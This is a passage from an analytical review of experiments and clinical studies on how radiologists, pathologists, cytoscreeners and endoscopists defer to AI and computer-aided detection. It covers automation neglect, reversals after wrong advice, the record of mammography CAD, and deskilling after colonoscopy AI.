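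The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers. When they saw its estimates, they shifted their own towards them, closing about 18% of the average gap, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to the patient's history, which the algorithm did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

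log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if not. A radiologist who gave both sources full weight would have b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave much less weight to the AI than to their own judgment. These weights apply to the logarithms of odds, so they can't be compared directly with the weight of advice described earlier.

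Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 8. Full weights would give odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist reaches only about 34%.

If this were the only mistake, AI would still help, just less than it could. But the radiologists also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. The radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Compared with 10%, the AI's figure looks like further evidence of disease, with a strength of nearly 4. Under the estimated weights, the radiologist then goes up to about 50%. But the AI's figure was probably based on the same patch, which it rated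 as less likely to be disease than the radiologist did. The sensible response may be to stay at 40% or come down a little.

The radiologists' behaviour fitted this pattern. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates, although using the same information correctly would have lowered them. AI assistance therefore helped when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the algorithm was unsure. It also did harm when radiologists had been confident, on their own, that nothing was wrong. On average, these effects cancelled out.

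Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on AI "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias as they define it. Their result is good evidence that radiologists don't simply copy the AI. It does not show that they are safe from its errors, because a person can give a tool too little weight on average and still accept its mistakes in some cases. Recognizing those cases is the important ability for control, and the radiologists were poor at it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. That arrangement would avoid deference by removing the person from many decisions.

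### Differences between readers

Averages also don't show that AI makes some radiologists more accurate and others less. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 radiologists from the same project, so their findings are not independent of Agarwal's. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a decrease of about 1.4 points to an increase of about 1.3. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the tool's effect was modest compared with the existing differences in skill.

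Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI help. This is stronger evidence than the differences by experience in the mammogram experiment, which had only five very experienced readers, and the aneurysm experiment, which had only nine readers in all. But Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit from a tool that was usually right, so experience could still protect people in the few cases where a tool raises a false alarm.

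Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill without AI on one set of cases and their benefit from AI on another, and found no statistically significant relationship between the two. Weaker radiologists had seemed to gain the most when the same cases were used for both measurements, but that pattern was a statistical illusion. A radiologist who happens to judge a case badly without AI will probably do better on it the second time, with or without help. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

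The size of the AI's error mattered more. When the AI was within 20 points of the right probability, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which happened in only 371 judgements, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Radiologists evidently failed to recognise some very bad estimates.

In contrast to Nottingham's results, overestimates of disease did more harm than underestimates of the same size. Moderate underestimates even left radiologists slightly more accurate. The display may explain part of the difference. This algorithm gave a probability for every condition, so radiologists could see and question a low estimate, whereas the mammography tool did not mark a cancer it missed. Yu and colleagues also measured average error in probabilities, not missed disease, and they warn against inferring a mental mechanism from the pattern.

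In Gaube's experiment, each radiologist received wrong advice only twice; 27.5% gave a wrong diagnosis both times and 28.3% gave one neither time. If every radiologist had an even chance of going wrong each time, a quarter would fail both times and a quarter neither time. The results are close to that, so they don't show that there are two types of doctor, and a hospital could not use a test this short to identify the doctors who need watching.

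### What the experiments can measure

Reading experiments differ in how often the tool is wrong and in whether the radiologists also read the images without it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, for example, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used a fake AI that was wrong less often than Dratsch's, and first had their six radiologists read the same chest X-rays unaided.

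| Experiment | Source of the advice | Cases with wrong advice | Unaided reading of the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Human experts, under an AI or human label | 2 of 8 | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 40, after ten correct | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 90 | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial tool | 28 of 60, chosen for the purpose | Yes, six weeks earlier |
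| Agarwal and colleagues | Research algorithm | The algorithm's own errors | Yes, for some of the radiologists |

Paired readings are the strongest feature of these designs because each reader serves as their own comparison. But all the Nottingham readers worked without AI first, so any other change over the six weeks would look like an effect of the tool. Agarwal and colleagues varied the order for most of their radiologists and found no evidence that the order affected accuracy, which makes this less of a concern.

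Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, accepts that the Dratsch and Nottingham experiments show that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not that they show how large the effect is in practice. Both experiments inflated the number of errors, the Dratsch experiment used a simulated tool, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The total harm from a tool depends on how often it is wrong, so test sets full of errors greatly exaggerate it. The harm from each error could be smaller or larger in a clinic than in the experiments.

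The effect could be larger in ordinary screening because readers in an experiment who meet an error in every second or third case have many chances to become suspicious. A screening reader may go months between the tool's misses, and theories of vigilance predict more deference under those conditions. People also behave differently when they know that a test set is full of cancers, and may keep searching when a tired reader in a clinic would stop. In the Swedish experiment, radiologists reading without AI found far more cancers, and cleared far fewer healthy women, than the original readers of the same mammograms did in ordinary screening.

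The effect could be smaller in clinical practice, because nobody in these experiments could harm a patient by being careless. Agarwal and colleagues partly tested this by offering some radiologists a chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. The offer made no significant difference, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. This suggests they took the task seriously, though a bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for someone's life.

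In British screening, two people normally read each mammogram, so the second reader might catch a cancer that the first missed. This protection would be weaker if both used the same tool and neither searched the unmarked areas. The Nottingham readers knew mammograms well but had little experience of reading them with AI. After a year with a tool, they might have learned what kinds of cancer it tends to miss, or come to rely on it even more.

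## Reading experiments with pathologists

Most of the radiologists in these experiments chose a category or decided whether to recall a woman, so their answers showed whether they had deferred to a tool, but rarely how much. Pathologists often have to give a number, which can move part of the way towards the tool's.

One such number is the share of cells in a piece of tissue that are tumour cells. Laboratories need this number before they test a tumour's DNA for mutations, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye. They have to judge the number of cells, not the area they cover, which is hard because cell types differ greatly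 in size. Their estimates for the same sample often disagree.

### An experiment with 28 experts

Rosbach and colleagues used this task to measure deference among 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other laboratory professional. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches from digitised slides, first without AI and then, after a two-week gap, with it. The software gave its own percentage, showed an example of what it classified as a tumour cell, and could put a coloured dot on every cell it had detected. For half the patches in each round, participants faced a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still enter an estimate after that.

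The software was a working model, so its mistakes were real. Rosbach and colleagues trained it on a single collection of breast cancer images, then applied it mostly to images from elsewhere. It was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the others.

AI reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

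### What the 7% counts

To count reversals, Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share. In 38 cases, a participant was correct alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate there. In another 29 cases, a participant gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. Participants who switched sides to match the AI were therefore wrong slightly more often than right, even though the AI reduced their average error.

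The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is these 38 reversals divided by all 560 AI-assisted estimates. Many of the 560 could not have produced such a reversal, because the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, misread the figure as 7 in every 100 cases where the pathologist had at first been correct. A better measure of control would be how often people defer to the AI when they are right and it is wrong. The paper doesn't report how many times the participant was right and the AI wrong, but the rate would be 19% if there were 200 such cases and 38% if there were 100.

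The threshold also distorts the count, because a change from 26% to 24% can be a reversal while a change from 80% to 30% can't. Some reversals might also have happened without the AI, since a pathologist who looks at the same patch twice may give estimates on different sides of 25%. Nobody in the experiment made a second estimate unaided, so we don't know how many of the 38 reversals the AI caused.

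### How far the estimates moved

The weight of advice captures smaller shifts. It was 0.5 for the pathologist in the earlier example, who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing the software's 60%. A pathologist who moved to 30% instead would score −0.5. Rosbach and colleagues mainly used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

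This also gives 0.5 for the first pathologist, but it gives 0.25 for the second, who moved away from the AI. Because it counts such a move as mild reliance, the participants' average of 0.51 may overstate how much they deferred.

A regression that keeps track of direction gave a similar picture. Leaving out a constant, it was:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The participants gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. They distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Even the worse advice seemed to shift their estimates towards it.

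These weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence. Suppose 60% of the cells in a patch are tumour cells, a pathologist carelessly says 30%, and the AI says 58%. On a second look, the pathologist would probably have come closer to 60% unaided, but in the regression, that improvement counts as the AI's influence. The same effect would make people look better at telling good advice from bad than they are. A second round without the AI would have shown how large this effect was.

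### Time pressure

Reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried people relied on the AI to save mental effort and so followed its mistakes further.

That is plausible, but 19 cases on each side are too few to establish it. The errors varied so widely that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried is stronger, because it draws on nearly all the estimates. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Part of this rise may come from hurried first estimates being less accurate, which would leave people more to correct on a second look.

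A timer on each image is also an unusual kind of pressure. In a pathology laboratory, the pressure comes from the backlog of cases. Researchers can observe that pressure better in studies of real patients, such as *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*.

### Experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues then tested who relied on the AI most:

reliance ≈ 0.51 − 0.06 × experience − 0.03 × confidence alone + 0.08 × confidence with AI

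Experience is coded from 0 (less than five years) to 3 (more than 15), and confidence from 0 to 4. Other things being equal, the most experienced participants therefore scored 0.18 lower than the least experienced, though the least experienced group had only two members. Lower reliance protects a pathologist from bad advice but can also mean ignoring good advice. This may be why experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI in the study by Yu and colleagues.

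Participants who had been more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, although this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence may have increased reliance, but participants rated their confidence after entering each estimate, so agreeing with the AI may equally have made them more confident.

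### When the tool repeats the pathologist's mistake

A tool can also do harm when its output matches a user's existing mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency of people to favour information that fits their existing beliefs. They selected cases where a participant's estimates were more than five points off both without the AI and with it. In 78 of these, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, and in 139 it was further away.

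Participants gave the AI's answer a weight of 0.60 when it echoed their mistake and 0.43 when it was further from their own answer. Their average confidence was also higher after an echo, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. The confidence result matters more for control because, when the AI echoes a pathologist's mistake, a second read exposes little disagreement between the two, and the pathologist feels surer of a wrong answer.

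The difference in weights is less certain. When two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the final answer followed. The simpler reliance measure also differed only slightly, at 0.55 and 0.49.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it had the opposite effect. Without the countdown, each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's left the final answer 0.65 points further from the AI's. With the countdown, the figure was 0.56. But people with no confirmation bias would produce the same figures if they always gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.35 without the countdown and 0.44 with it. The drop may only be another sign that hurried people relied more on the AI.

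### Wrong output in other pathology tasks

An experiment on liver cancer gives clearer evidence that wrong output causes errors, because it compared the same pathologists with and without the software, regardless of their first answers. According to *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose more than fourfold when the software was right and fell to about a quarter when it was wrong. A pathologist who would be right 60% of the time alone would therefore be right about 28% of the time when the software was wrong. Wrong output reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

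In *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people lose a right answer when the AI is wrong, a narrower rate that Rosbach's 7% does not give. They asked 32 pathologists, trainees and medical students to look for mitoses (dividing cells) in images of brain tumours, then to search the same images with AI three months later. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer about 73.5% of the time, so they lost it in roughly one case in four, despite an on-screen notice to rely on their own judgement. As in Rosbach's experiment, some of these losses may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

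Losses from wrong AI output can be much rarer when the software misses few cancers. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 115 throat slides with and without AI, in random order. Among 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed about 54 cancers alone and 35 with AI. Only five of those 35 were cancers that the same pathologist had found unaided and then missed after wrong AI output.

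In all five, the screen showed the software's confidence as low. Gitau wants software to show its confidence so that experts know where to look, but here the less experienced pathologists followed the wrong output anyway. Two specialists also missed cancers the software had missed, but chose a diagnosis closer to the truth. With so few errors, this is only weak evidence that specialist training helps.

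*Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi et al., 2022) also found that telling people about a tool may not change how they use it. AI raised the share of correct grades for prostate biopsies from 87% to 92%, but telling participants how accurate the algorithm was and how it worked made no significant difference. If people deferred rationally, this information should matter, at least when it differs from what they had assumed. But CAP Today points out that the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not verify that respondents were pathologists.

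Planted errors produced the largest effect. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, gave ten pathology experts images of dogs' skin tumours with the mitoses already labelled. The researchers had secretly removed a fifth of the correct labels and added as many false ones. The experts left 71% to 84% of the false labels in place, depending on how convincing they were. Working unaided, they had marked 14% to 26% of the same cells as mitoses. They also overlooked more of the mitoses whose labels had been removed, finding 41% of the easiest ones, compared with 66% unaided.

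The experts were labelling images, and leaving a false label in place required no action. This may explain why they accepted so many false marks, whereas the Nottingham radiologists dismissed many of theirs. Difficulty also mattered. In a simpler task, sorting clearly different cells from horses with asthma, the experts corrected 78% of the planted misclassifications, close to the 86% of those cells they had classified correctly alone. This fits the theory that people defer more when output is hard to check.

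### Why the 7% looks small

Rosbach's 7% seems reassuring beside the large falls in the mammography experiments. But each experiment counted something different.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct first answers reversed after wrong advice | All AI-assisted estimates | 7% |
| Gu and colleagues | Correct first answers lost after wrong advice | Cases where the person was right and the AI wrong | About 27% |
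| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | Cancers found alone but missed after wrong output | All AI-assisted readings of cancer slides | 1.6% |
| Marzahl and colleagues | False labels left in place | All false labels | 71–84% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers found by the median reader | Cancers that the tool missed | 71% alone, 39% with AI |

The choice of denominator alone can make a large effect look small. The Nottingham tool missed 14 cancers among 60 cases, so a fall of 32 percentage points means that a reader loses four or five of those 14. Rosbach and colleagues divided their reversals by all estimates. Dividing the four or five lost cancers by all 60 cases in the same way also gives about 7%.

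The match is a coincidence and does not mean that pathologists and radiologists defer equally. Rosbach's participants saw a percentage for every patch, which is easier to question than a missing mark. The tools were also wrong at different rates. Dratsch's results can't give a reversal rate because that experiment had no unaided readings.

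## Evidence from earlier detection software

In most of these experiments, doctors used an unfamiliar tool for a few hours. American clinics, by contrast, routinely used computer-aided detection, an older kind of mammogram software, for more than a decade, and researchers could check cancer registries to see which women had cancer.

### Many marks, few cancers

Current tools use deep learning, trained on labelled images. Programmers largely specified what the older software looked for, such as clusters of tiny bright specks (calcifications) and dense masses. The software marked every spot that fitted. Readers were supposed to use it for a second read and decide whether any marked spot needed further tests.

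An early evaluation of ImageChecker, a leading product, put its sensitivity at about 90%, but the software placed an average of two marks on each woman's mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 82% of the cases without cancer. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that, even on the most optimistic view of its benefits, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

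In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, suppose such software marks 90 of the cancers and 70% of the healthy women. One in 78 of the marked women has cancer, compared with one in 298 of the unmarked women and one in 100 overall. A mark therefore gives the reader very little information, while the absence of marks is quite reassuring, even though the designers intended the marks to be the informative signal.

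### How payment spread the software

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. Two years later, Congress had Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pay an extra $15 for a mammogram if software analysed the digitised film, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The extra payment had risen to $19.13 by March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

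Clinics earned this money for using the software, whether or not it helped them find cancer. Clinics used the software on less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and on 74% of those for Medicare patients by 2008. Joshua Fenton, a doctor who studied its effects, told Health Imaging for its article *AIM* that use "skyrocketed" despite uncertainty about safety and effectiveness. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year. The software's rapid spread also made it harder to evaluate, because fewer clinics worked without it.

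### Cancers without a mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues investigated how often readers miss a cancer that the software has failed to mark. An earlier British trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker software, contained too few such cancers, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases. These included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had left nine of these unmarked and had marked the other 11 only in the wrong place.

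Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the new cases with the software's marks and found only 52% of the cancers. The software might have misled them, or the cancers might have been unusually hard to see, so Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks. Those readers found 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
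|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women with no mark | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly right. Experienced readers who looked again, knowing where each tumour was, thought six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. With those six excluded, readers still found only 33% of the unmarked cancers when using the software, compared with 54% without it.

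The main weakness is that the two conditions had different readers, who were not randomly assigned. Readers with the software also did 9 points worse on the cancers it marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That difference may be chance, or these readers may have been less inclined to recall women, which would fit their better results on healthy women. Subtracting 9 points from the gap on unmarked cancers leaves 16 points, or less if the correct marks did help.

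The experimenters had told everyone to look at the films as usual before looking at the marks. This instruction evidently did not prevent the harm, perhaps because nobody had to write down a decision before seeing the marks.

Some readers also failed to notice how much worse the software performed. It had missed about a third of the cancers in the earlier trial and two-thirds in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion. Five thought its marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

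The earlier trial had found no significant average effect on sensitivity or specificity. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed its data and found that the average may have hidden opposite effects on different readers. For the 44 less accurate readers, the software raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most accurate readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%. Without the software, the less accurate readers found 29% of those hard cancers, more than the most accurate readers found with it.

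This resembles the study of spelling checkers, in which unflagged errors harmed skilled writers most. But Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between groups after looking at the results, and six readers are very few. People chosen for high scores on one reading also tend to score lower on the next, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because readers' overall accuracy was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but that is not a strong reason to rule it out.

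### The record in American clinics

Fenton and colleagues studied what happened when clinics adopted the software. They linked 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002 to records of who was diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that period.

At those seven, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Doctors performed about 20% more biopsies per mammogram. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the increase could easily have been chance. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review, cites the study as evidence that the software made radiologists less accurate overall.

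The harm here came from false alarms, whereas Alberdi's readers raised fewer false alarms with the software. The American radiologists were still far from copying the software. If it placed about two marks on each case, they saw about 2,000 marks per 1,000 women and recalled about 31 more women than before. They must have dismissed nearly all the marks, but the few they acted on raised the recall rate by almost a third.

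A larger study that NEJM Clinician summarises found much less harm across 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006. At the centres that adopted the software, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change. The harm may have been smaller because radiologists had learned to ignore false marks, because the software had improved, or because the seven facilities in the first study were unusual.

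Lehman and colleagues then studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the software was no longer new. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, though with the software they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

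Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Because the same radiologists read under both conditions, differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the gap.

Other differences might explain the gap. The two sets of mammograms came from different women, and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult cases. Some radiologists worked at one clinic that had the software and another that did not. For this comparison, the researchers adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram, but not for the clinic or the year. The six-point gap also amounts to only about 15 cancers, because these radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without the software, which would include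 about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

### When the machine chooses what the human sees

Cervical cancer screening is a counterpart in pathology, with a stronger design. A cytoscreener, who checks samples of cells from the cervix, normally searches the whole slide under a microscope. In the automated systems, a computer first scans the slide, selects the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells, and presents them on an automated microscope. These systems narrowed what the person looked at, whereas the mammography software added marks to an image that the reader could see in full. Supporters expected less fatigue and higher sensitivity, according to *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*.

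*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested two such systems in Manchester on samples from 72,837 women. It randomly assigned about a third of the samples to manual reading alone and the rest to both manual and automation-assisted reading, which allowed a comparison of the two methods on the same 48,271 slides.

With automation, cytoscreeners detected 8% fewer cases of moderate or severe precancerous change or cancer. If they found 79 of 100 such cases manually, they would find about 73 with automation. Specificity rose by only 0.6%, and Kitchener and colleagues recommended against using the systems.

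In most of the missed cases, the computer had selected the abnormal cells, but the person looking at them had not recognised them as abnormal. Cytoscreeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with automation and generally found the work more monotonous, so their attention may have weakened. Abnormal cells may also be harder to recognise in a few selected fields than on a whole slide. The trial does not show which explanation is correct.

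One of the systems also classified 22% of slides as needing no human review, and these slides contained only 3.1% of the serious disease that the trial detected. Kitchener and colleagues therefore had more confidence in letting the system clear some slides by itself than in having people read the fields it chose.

In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*, Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite result for sensitivity, finding 20% more high-grade abnormalities with an automated system than with manual reading on 1,500 archived slides. If such abnormalities were as rare in these slides as in the Manchester trial, the difference would be only three or four slides, so the much larger Manchester trial is stronger evidence.

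### Poor software, changed behaviour or different clinics

Poor software can't lower sensitivity by itself. A radiologist who searches every image as carefully as before and treats the software's marks only as extra suggestions will find at least as many cancers as without them, however bad the marks are. If sensitivity really falls, radiologists must have changed how they search or how they decide. But a measured fall may instead reflect differences in the women screened, the radiologists or the clinics.

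| Comparison | What it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton: the same clinics before and after adoption | Lasting differences between clinics | Changes in staff, patients or practice over the same years |
| Lehman: the same radiologists with and without the software | Differences in skill between radiologists | Differences between patients, clinics and years |
| Alberdi: the same cases, different readers | Differences between patients | Differences between the two groups of readers |
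| Povyakalo: the same readers and the same cases | Differences between patients and between readers | Ordinary inconsistency between two readings |
| Kitchener: the same slides read both ways | Differences between patients | Differences between the staff who read each way, as well as monotony, speed or the narrower view |

In the British trial, when the same reader read the same case twice, the two recall decisions differed about 28% of the time. The order of the two conditions was random, so this inconsistency should not favour either one on average, but it makes individual changes of mind hard to interpret.

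To show that readers defer to the software, researchers also need to know which cancers it marked. If they do defer, losses in detection should be concentrated among the unmarked cancers, as they were in Alberdi's experiment. Fenton and Lehman did not report this, so their results show that the software had little or no benefit in ordinary practice but do not explain why. The most informative study would randomly show or hide the marks in routine screening, record them even when hidden, and follow the women for interval cancers. It would have to be very large, since Fenton and colleagues estimated that measuring an effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

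A large British randomised trial produced a favourable result, but on a different question. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* compared one reader using the software with two readers without it, and concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two. That is useful to a screening programme short of staff, but it doesn't show whether the single reader became worse at finding unmarked cancers, because finding more of the marked ones could have made up for any loss.

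### What has changed since

Current tools are much more accurate. They produce fewer false marks, have matched radiologists in several studies, and have done better in large screening trials than the old software did in American clinics. Fenton and Lehman's finding of no benefit is therefore a poor guide to how these tools affect patients on average.

The effect on unmarked cancers is more likely to carry over to current tools. In the Nottingham experiment with a current tool, readers' sensitivity to the cancers it missed fell at least as much as in Alberdi's experiment. Better accuracy also gives readers more reason to defer. In the earlier examples, one in 298 women left unmarked by the old software had cancer, compared with one in 892 for the more accurate tool, which marked only a tenth of healthy women.

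Hospitals also use the newer tools differently from the older software. The old instructions were to read each case unaided before checking the software's marks, but many radiologists now look at the tool's output during their first read. Some programmes use the tool's score to decide how many people read a case, which is closer to how the cervical systems were used than to how radiologists used the old marks on mammograms.

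Newer cervical software has also improved on the Manchester results. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, found that reading with AI was more sensitive than manual reading, with little loss of specificity. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, one pathologist's average time per slide fell from 137 seconds to 44 with AI assistance. In the larger study, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal results. Most of those women were probably healthy, but agreement would also have been this high if the cytologists knew the AI's answer and deferred to it.

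## What happens to skill when the tool is taken away

No published study appears to have tested radiologists or pathologists without AI both before and after months of working with it. Sánchez searched four medical databases up to August 2026 and found only one study with direct evidence on unaided skill after AI use, a colonoscopy study. The review left out at least three other colonoscopy studies, so it could also have missed work in radiology. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound sonographers, reports no direct evidence of deskilling in that field either.

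Heudel (2026), a review of deskilling among physicians in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, lists examples from radiology and pathology. They include a 12% rise in false-positive recalls when AI gave radiologists wrong prompts, and pathologists who reversed diagnoses under time pressure. These examples are evidence of deference at most, because neither involves doctors who worked without a tool after using it for a long time.

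### Why colonoscopy is the nearest substitute

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly withdraws it, watching the video for growths on the bowel wall. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor removes them. The AI tool draws a box around anything on the screen that resembles a growth, so an endoscopist using it is in much the same position as a radiologist doing a concurrent read.

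Skill is also easier to measure in colonoscopy than in breast screening. A pathologist examines what the endoscopist removes, so the clinic soon knows whether it was an adenoma. Many clinics already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

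The comparison with radiology has limits. The endoscopist controls the camera, and the tool can mark only what the camera shows. If the doctor withdraws the camera too quickly or doesn't look behind a fold, a growth that stays out of view will be missed even with the tool. A lower detection rate can therefore come from hasty camera work as well as from a weaker ability to spot growths. The rate also depends heavily on the patients. In the Polish study described next, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones.

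### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

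Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

Detection fell at all four centres, but unevenly. It fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large falls, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three. This can explain why detection fell most at the best centres, but the same effect should have raised detection at the weaker centres, where it also fell.

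The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the drop, though they did only about a quarter of the later unaided colonoscopies. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Nobody has explained the difference, but the two groups may have worked at different centres.

The data show no similar fall in detection of the most dangerous growths. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found six cancers before the tool arrived and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

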